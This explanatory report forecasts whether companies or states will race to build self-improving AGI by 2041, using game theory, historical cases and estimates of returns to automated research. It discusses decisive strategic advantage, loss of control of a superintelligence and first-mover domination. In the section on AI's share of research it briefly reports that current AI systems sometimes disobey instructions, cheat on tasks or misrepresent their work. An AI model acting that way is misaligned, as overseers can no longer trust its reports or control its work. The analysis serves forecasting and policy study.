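# How likely is a winner-takes-all race to recursive AGI by 2041, and when would it begin?

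## What would count as a winner-takes-all race to recursive AGI?

A winner-takes-all race to recursive AGI is a hypothetical contest in which leading companies or states openly compete to build an AI that can design its own successors, each believing that whoever succeeds first will gain a lead the others cannot close. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. It is recursive if it can also design a more capable system, which can then do the same. Politicians, AI companies and their critics already argue over whether such a race is under way, but they often mean different things by it. Forecasting whether one will exist by the end of 2041, and when it would begin, requires a definition precise enough to check.

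The term "AGI" alone is a poor test of who has won the race, because people disagree about what it means. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set the bar at the most competent humans rather than merely capable ones, and they note that a few writers maintain AGI has already arrived. The race depends on the ability to design a successor, which may come early. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is work those companies already do themselves. A competitor might therefore have a system that is excellent at AI research but still poor at legal work. Pursuing such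 a system counts here as pursuing recursive AGI if its backers expect its successors to become general.

### From Good to the "intelligence recursion"

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument tacitly repeats its central step, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker.

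Good's argument was about machines overtaking humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added the rivalry between builders in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Bostrom considered whether the first project to reach it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and general superiority great enough for complete world domination. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, prefers a stricter definition, under which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

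*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) extended the argument to security policy. It uses "intelligence recursion" to mean fully autonomous AI research by a population of AIs, in contrast to the older picture of one program editing itself. In its example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, so 10,000 copies would nominally equal a million researchers. Even if they sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

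A tenfold speedup might also make being first very important. A developer that runs at ten times the normal pace for six months before any rival can do the same gains five years of ordinary progress, while the rival gains six months. Ord argues that recursive improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the prospect of a "strategic monopoly" on power attracts states, and that a recursion could let its owner outpace rivals even if the improvements never became explosive.

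*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to develop superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, automated AI research turns a small lead into one that nobody can close, and the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and other technologies that let it neutralise its opponents easily. The doctrine also assumes that the winner keeps control of its AI. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect much the same pace of progress but reject that assumption. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without upending the economic or military order, so they don't expect it to give any one actor overwhelming power.

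### Self-improvement, explosion and the returns to research

Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in a narrow and a wide sense, which explains much of the disagreement about whether it has begun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, helped to establish the term from 2001 onward. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task. Ord uses the term far more inclusively, for any feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, even if humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade. In that wide sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Recursive AGI belongs with what *How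 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls "autonomous recursive self-improvement", in which systems generate, evaluate and implement most of the successive improvements with limited human direction. The paper warns against treating research assistance as evidence of this.

An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop. Chan and colleagues define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on explosions driven by software, in which the gains come entirely from better algorithms, data and code. New chips and factories take years to build, but a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once.

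Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If *r* is 1, each doubling of cumulative effort takes as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 41% longer, so progress slows. A race can still happen when *r* is 1 or less, because competitors act on what they expect.

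### A four-part test

People apply the word "race" to almost any rivalry over AI, including rivalry over sales. The following test is this report's own. A single race, in the sense of one contest that the competitors think will decide everything, exists when four conditions hold:

1. Priority: at least two leading competitors make recursive AGI a resourced priority.
2. Belief: they act on the belief that the first to succeed gains a lead others cannot close.
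3. Recognition: governments, rivals and informed observers publicly recognise this, and each knows that the others do.
4. Date: all this holds by the end of 2041.

A leading competitor is either a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its day) or a state that directs or controls one. "Resourced" means the competitor sets aside so much money, staff and compute (the hardware and time needed to train, test and run AI models) for AI that designs AI that it has to give up something else it wants. Neither an announced goal nor a large general AI budget is enough.

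The hardest condition to check is whether companies believe that the winner will take all. A company has ordinary commercial reasons to automate its research, because cheaper and faster research gives it an edge, even if only a temporary one. Stronger evidence would be conduct that makes sense only if second place is worth very little, such as giving up large revenues to keep scarce compute for internal research, or taking risks that a patient competitor would refuse. Statements are weaker evidence. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This comes close to stating that belief outright, but the deck was written to raise money.

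The belief condition does not require companies to expect a decisive strategic advantage, because two companies hoping for a permanent lead in AI could race for it as though nothing else mattered, even if neither thought of dominating governments.

Requiring public recognition excludes secret races. They might be just as dangerous as public ones, but nobody could settle a forecast about them, and competitors who do not know of each other are not racing in the ordinary sense. It is enough that the competitors, the governments concerned and most informed specialists openly treat the contest as real. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it, because they use their newest systems internally first. Public recognition may therefore come months or years after the racing begins, in which case this test would give a later starting date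 than a historian with access to the files would.

The race begins on the first day that priority, belief and recognition all hold at once, and that day must fall on or before 31 December 2041. A race that started in 2030 and ended with a treaty in 2035 would count.

### The race, the prize and the finish

Whether the race happens, whether its prize is real and whether anyone reaches it are separate questions. Two governments could race to build recursive AGI and then find that every lead disappears within months because rivals copy the winner's methods. The prize could also be real but go to a developer that automated its research while its competitors were still sceptical, so that there was a winner but no race. Or competitors could race through the whole of the 2030s without any of them building recursive AGI. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automated AI research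 have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but competitors can still race towards that level.

Forecasters underestimate the chance of a race if they multiply it by the chance that the first mover could dominate. If a forecaster puts these at 40% and 30% and treats them as independent, the product is 12%. That is the chance that a race happens and the first mover could dominate, while the chance of a race is still 40%. Evidence about the technology still affects the chance of a race, because it influences what executives and officials believe.

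Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence, but they think China may feel compelled to start if American talk of a race takes hold. Widespread talk of a race therefore makes one more likely, but it doesn't count as a race.

### Companies and states

A race between companies, between states, or between a mix of the two could meet the test. What the winner gains and how the losers can respond depend on which kind of race it is. A company would mainly gain a lead in AI and the markets that follow from it. Its government can regulate it, cut off its supplies or take it over, so even a company that beat all the others would not dominate its own state, at least at first. States have no such authority above them. Chan and colleagues describe how a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations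 into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and how that prospect could tempt rivals into threats or pre-emptive action.

Two companies in the same country could satisfy the priority condition. Their government would still have to recognise the contest as a winner-takes-all race, but it would not need to join. If a state funds and directs a national champion, the two count as one competitor, since otherwise they could be counted as racing each other. A state that only buys a company's products or encourages it does not count as a competitor.

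### Four outcomes and the mixed cases

If the single race does not happen, the world will look like one of three alternatives.

- Limited races: urgent competition for a particular capability, such as cyber operations or advanced chips, without the belief that it decides everything.
- Incremental competition: ordinary rivalry over better, cheaper and more widely used AI products.
- Restraint: rules, agreements or voluntary limits keep competitors from running the single race.

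Takahashi earlier sorted possible futures into scenarios that range from a single dominant superintelligence to machines that never reach human level. He divides them by what the technology permits and whether one agent ends up in control. This report divides them by what competitors do, which an observer could judge in 2041 even if experts still disagreed about how powerful AI could ultimately become.

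Real situations will mix these outcomes, but a forecast must assign each possible world to exactly one of them so that the probabilities add up to 100%. If the single race exists at any time before the deadline, that is the outcome, even if ordinary competition continues around it. If it never exists, the classification depends on the situation at the end of 2041. The outcome is then restraint if the limits bind, meaning that at least two competitors had the means and the wish to race and the limits stopped them. A joint declaration that leaves every research budget unchanged does not qualify. If there is no binding restraint, an urgent contest for one capability counts as a limited race, and everything else is incremental competition.

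Some of the classifications are odd. If Washington and Beijing signed a binding agreement while two American companies kept racing openly, the outcome would count as a single race. One competitor racing alone would not. Two states that build automated AI researchers only to improve their hacking are in a limited race, which becomes a single race when they start to act as if the first to succeed wins everything. Two secret programmes would be classified by whatever competition was visible, which would badly understate the danger.

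### An example

Suppose a government announces that its country is in an AI race it must win. Its budget pays for data centres, power lines, and grants to hospitals and small firms that adopt AI. Newspapers at home and abroad report that the race has begun.

The priority condition is not met, because the budget sets nothing aside for AI that designs AI, and the data centres can serve chatbots and drug discovery just as well as recursive research. The belief condition is not met either, whatever the speech said. Spending on adoption pays off gradually, even for a country that doesn't come first, so it is an odd choice for a government that expects the first mover to take everything. The newspapers are right that there is a race, but it is incremental competition, or a limited race if the government is also scrambling to secure chips before its rivals can. That classification would change if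 the government reserved a large share of the data centres for automated AI research at the expense of adoption, a rival did the same, and both publicly treated second place as a permanent defeat. The change could come quickly because the buildings and power are already in place.

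## Why might competitors converge on a single race?

Two competitors can end up in a winner-takes-all race because each fears the other will race, even if both would rather hold back and even if the prize doesn't exist. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how strongly each must believe in the prize, or suspect its rival of racing, for this to happen.

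### A race in numbers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first, and it gains more than the other. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control over the AI.

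These numbers are invented to illustrate the model. If the winner takes all, the country that finishes first gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Otherwise, the second country catches up and each gets 50. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to finish first, but a country that races while the other holds back has an 80% chance. If either country races, both lose 12 points. Country A's expected payoff then depends on how likely it thinks a winner-takes-all outcome is.

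| Country A | Country B | A's payoff if it puts "winner takes all" at 20% | A's payoff if it puts it at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Holds back | 44 | 56 |
| Holds back | Races | 32 | 20 |
| Races | Races | 38 | 38 |

At 20%, A prefers to hold back as long as B does, but prefers to race if B races. At 60%, A prefers to race whatever B does. If B reasons the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 38 points each, although each would have had 50 if both had held back.

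Racing becomes the better choice when the probability that the winner takes all exceeds 40%. Racing alone raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, which is worth 30 points if the winner takes all and nothing otherwise. The expected gain therefore exceeds the 12-point cost when that probability is above 12/30. In general, Abraham and colleagues find that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*, where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second, *c* is the shared cost, and *x* is the chance that a country that holds back still beats one that races.

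Once the rival starts racing, the threshold falls from 40% to zero. Both countries will then lose 12 points whether or not the second one races, so any chance that the winner takes all is reason enough to join. The threshold reaches zero only because the model assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If a second racer added 3 points to each country's loss, the threshold would be 10%.

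A country usually has to guess what its rival is doing. With the original numbers, if A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will race, A's threshold is 20%. A country can therefore decide to race because it suspects its rival will, even if it thinks a winner-takes-all outcome is unlikely. Suppose no winner could actually take all, and each country puts the chance at only 5% but is sure the other puts it at 60%. Both will race, and both will lose 12 points for nothing. An outside observer would find it hard to tell this race from one between countries that believe in the prize, because the countries make the same sacrifices in either case.

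### The security dilemma and the approach of AGI

Scholars of international relations call a closely related problem the security dilemma. When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in response, which leaves everyone poorer and no safer. Abraham and colleagues note that this is especially likely when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. AI makes such judgements difficult. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two governments may reach very different views of who is ahead.

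*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that the decision to race can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A country that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival a reason to race too, and may convince the rival that mutual restraint was never possible.

The temptation to race also grows as AGI seems to get closer. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive by chance in any round, and let both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Each country chooses once whether to race or hold back. In the 60% case above, a country gains 6 points by racing alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the country will still hold back if doing so earns it about 0.7 points a year more before AGI arrives, for example because it spends more on products that people use. If the chance is 50%, holding back must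 earn it 6 points a year more. Competitors might therefore put off racing for years and then start quickly once they think AGI is near, even if their opinion of the prize has not changed.

### How much safety the racers give up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race already under way to find how many precautions the teams will abandon to win it. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

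In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more, where *µ* measures how widely capability varies. Teams therefore take fewer precautions as enmity or the number of teams grows. They take more as *µ* grows, because a team gains little from reducing safety when capability varies widely.

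The table below applies their formulas to teams with maximum enmity and a *µ* of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous here because teams can use it to tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak may give up safety to have any chance of winning. When all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to give up enough safety to discourage the runner-up. It can be careful when it has a big lead but becomes reckless when the contest is close.

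But extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that gambled. With a *µ* of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%. Public information can also be safer than private information when both skill and enmity matter little.

Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' decisions to invest. The model therefore can't show how likely a race is, but it suggests how one could intensify without anyone deciding that it should. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which each team trims its precautions slightly and the others respond, until all of them reach a level of risk that may be very high.

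### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. If so, a state that sees itself losing has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage makes losing control more likely. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions.

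They think secrecy is a poor way to escape the race, because rivals keep pace if spies can steal the leader's research and may use force if it stays secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racing state gets 2 and the other gets 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, but each state prefers mutual restraint.

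With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The 20% column in the first table is also a trust dilemma, but there a state needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race are so extreme that states could cooperate even if their ability to check on each other were imperfect. A government that thinks the dangers are moderate would want much more reassurance.

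The type of game therefore depends on how governments rate the risk of losing control. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models two equally matched sides. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. The threshold rises to 50% if losing control would be only as bad as winning would be good. It doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state that races alone can't be beaten. Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that risks which build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

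Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reject the prisoner's dilemma, though their payoffs support restraint less than they suggest. They start with a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then cut mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. With these changes, racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and still beats it if the rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

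### The racers' best reply

Supporters of racing can accept that mutual restraint would be best and still argue that nobody can count on it. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable because a country could easily break out of it and would gain so much by doing so. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can keep nuclear weapons unused and retaliate if attacked, but Ash thinks building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back from building it would have nothing to retaliate with.

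This is a strong reply, and an example from Katzke and Futerman supports it. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would then build the superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could spend part of it on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team known to be far ahead takes more precautions. However, a rival that responds by racing shrinks the lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan works only if China doesn't go to war to stop it and the American government cares enough about safety to slow down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry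 World House, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be more dangerous than the race itself. If so, competitors would have a reason to get through it quickly.

The racers are right that a race would be hard to leave, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, the best response to a rival that races is to race. But if governments face a trust dilemma, in theory they could either race or hold back together, and which they do may depend on an intelligence report or a speech.

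### Four historical cases

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, began largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. The German army concluded in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and German research continued only on a small scale. American investigators established in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the project went on. The contest was secret, and for most of it the United States was racing alone, which does not count as a single race under the four-part test. The United States also did not keep its lead for long. As Katzke and Futerman note, key information leaked to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

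In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, the United States overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. Minval, an Azerbaijani news site summarising an article in *Foreign Policy*, reports that the US Air Force forecast 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. Historians usually put the actual number at about four. The Air Force had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, but the Soviet government chose not to build that many. People could easily make the same mistake with data centres. Rendall and colleagues compare today's talk of an AI race to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles, fits that description. Satellite photographs had exposed the error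 by late 1961, but the American build-up continued and the Soviet Union later matched it. The mistaken forecast had helped to start an arms race, though one limited to a single kind of weapon.

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not formally commit to one until August 1964. In between, Kennedy even proposed a joint expedition. At its peak, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending, so the race was certainly a well-funded priority. Being first also mattered more than usual, because few people would remember the second country to land. But this too was a limited race, and the prize was prestige. After the landing in 1969, the United States cancelled its last planned missions and the Soviet Union turned to space stations.

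Electricity transformed industry and war without setting off a winner-takes-all race. Companies fought hard over standards, as Thomas Edison's and George Westinghouse's did in the late 1880s, but no government believed that the first country to electrify would rule the others. The benefits came from decades of wiring factories and homes, and latecomers could buy or copy the equipment. Katzke and Futerman cite work by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout an economy. That work suggests that if AI develops gradually, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier.

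The bomb and the Moon landing became races partly because each had a finish that everyone could recognise, which electricity lacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say there is no "GDP race" for the same reason, and they think only a decisive strategic advantage could give an AI race a finish. Fear also drove American leaders, who could not see how far Germany or the Soviet Union had got and thought coming second would be intolerable. AI is like electricity in its range of uses, but a system that designs its own successors would give an AI race a finish.

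None of the four cases meets the full test for a single race. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives one in six, or 17%. If any urgent contest entered by a government counts, three of the four cases qualify and the rule gives 67%. Under the full test, adding 20 other general-purpose technologies that produced no single race lowers the estimate to about 4%.

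Such figures are too unstable to be more than a starting point. People remember the bomb, the missiles and the Moon landing because they became races, so the sample leaves out the many technologies that could have started a race but didn't. The three cases are also closely related, since all involved the United States within 30 years and two were contests with the Soviet Union. Governments ran all three programmes, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and have customers to serve in the meantime.

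## Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI research would sustain its own acceleration if each improvement in AI sped up research enough to make the next one arrive sooner, even without more chips or human researchers. The available estimates suggest that this feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. If it became strong enough, competitors would have a reason to hurry beyond the ordinary benefit of cheaper research.

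### How much of the work AI already does

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set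 the priorities.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides an outside measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's figures, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onward. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

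METR can no longer measure the best models this way because, as Ord notes, it says its current tasks can't support estimates beyond 16 hours. Even below that ceiling, evidence about the longer tasks is thin. Tadepalli counts 31 tasks that METR puts at eight hours or more, but only five of those lengths come from timing people who completed the task, and the rest are researchers' estimates. METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than real research and can be scored automatically.

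AI progress has not sped up nearly as much as these figures might suggest. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They add that people have to step in because today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They also note that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work faster. In some tests, however, AI has been better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

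AI could write most of the code without doubling the pace of research. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it instantly. The researcher saves 40% of the working day and can do about 1.7 times as much work. Most of the remaining time goes to running experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next, which faster coding doesn't shorten.

### How the loop works

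The loop has two steps. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI.

A developer whose AI could do a researcher's job could run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate how many from the number of tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write. OpenAI has enough compute to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research, models generate about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day. Dividing these figures gives a workforce of 20 million, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than today's models do.

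Each improvement then adds to this workforce. A more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies, and each copy of a more capable model gets more done. But researchers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The returns to research effort, *r*, show which effect is stronger. This is the number of times automated labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

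Suppose AI does all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips, and the developer needs 12 months to double the total research it has ever done. The next doubling will require twice as much work. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce is by then only 1.4 times as large, so that work takes 17 months. If *r* is 1, the workforce has doubled and the work again takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce is 2.8 times as large and the work takes 8.5 months. The gap between these cases widens with each further doubling.

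| *r* | First doubling of research effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 | 11.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.8 years |

Progress continues when *r* is below 1, but each further gain takes longer than the last. With an *r* of 0.5, the workforce is nearly six times its original size after five doublings of cumulative research effort.

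### Estimates of *r* and the tenfold speed-up

Nobody can measure *r* directly, because no developer has fully automated its research. Researchers instead estimate it by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, which is for language models, excludes values below 1. Tadepalli also lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

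Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*, to see what these values would mean after full automation. Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the research workforce, *λ* measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so progress accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, which in this model means that *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1.

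Averaged over the three subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements alone now take to double training efficiency. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that *r* stays at its historical level, and that neither compute nor data runs short. It also uses a surprisingly high *λ* of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli take *λ* to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With *λ* at 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If software efficiency also starts by tripling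 each year, a common estimate, instead of doubling every 4.5 months, the speed-up takes a little over three years. These changes only delay the speed-up, but an *r* below 1 would prevent it.

The historical estimates could be too high or too low. Compute grew quickly over the same years, and some advances, such as the transformer architecture behind modern language models, bring large gains only with large amounts of compute. Some of the gains attributed to software may therefore have come from added compute, in which case *r* would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill's measure of research effort, a count of published authors, may also miss people in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little.

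### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the feedback is now, while humans still do much of the work. It measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

By their figures, a 1% gain in efficiency from better algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. Each extra point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so research effort rises by about 0.6%. In the past, efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so the extra effort eventually makes efficiency rise by a further 0.6%. The next trip around the loop adds about 0.3%, and later gains keep shrinking. In total, the original 1% grows to about 2.4%, so the loop already amplifies progress,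 but progress can't keep accelerating without more people or chips.

The loop can sustain itself only if a 1% gain leads to at least another 1%. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each extra point to make research about 15% more productive, compared with 9% now. They see ample evidence that this percentage has been rising, and do not rule out that it will reach the required level soon.

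The 9% comes from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than efficiency, each unit of effort yields less, and the threshold should be higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

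An acceleration could also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose efficiency depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the compute, making one of them a million times more efficient would only halve the total compute needed. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Some improvements also have limits, since software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

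The acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve very quickly at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but not much at work that is harder to check. Self-improvement needs only the ability to optimise algorithms, so a competitor could have a research system that kept getting better at improving itself but had little effect on the wider economy. That would be a much smaller prize than the one people assume in a winner-takes-all race.

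### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

Many models of the loop treat research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model distinguishes capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (how much research each unit of compute produces on those tasks).

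An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough, because fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. Efficiency gains alone let AI get through its own tasks faster and faster, but research still has to wait for humans to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do almost everything, but the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

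Tadepalli turns this into two conditions:

- Efficiency: the growth rate of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of research effort, must exceed 1.
- Capability: the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − *σ*) times the growth rate of research effort, must exceed 1.

*σ* measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. At 0, extra work can't make up for any shortfall, and the closer *σ* is to 1, the less the remaining human tasks slow research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, taken from a model of the wider economy, because nobody has estimated *σ* for AI research.

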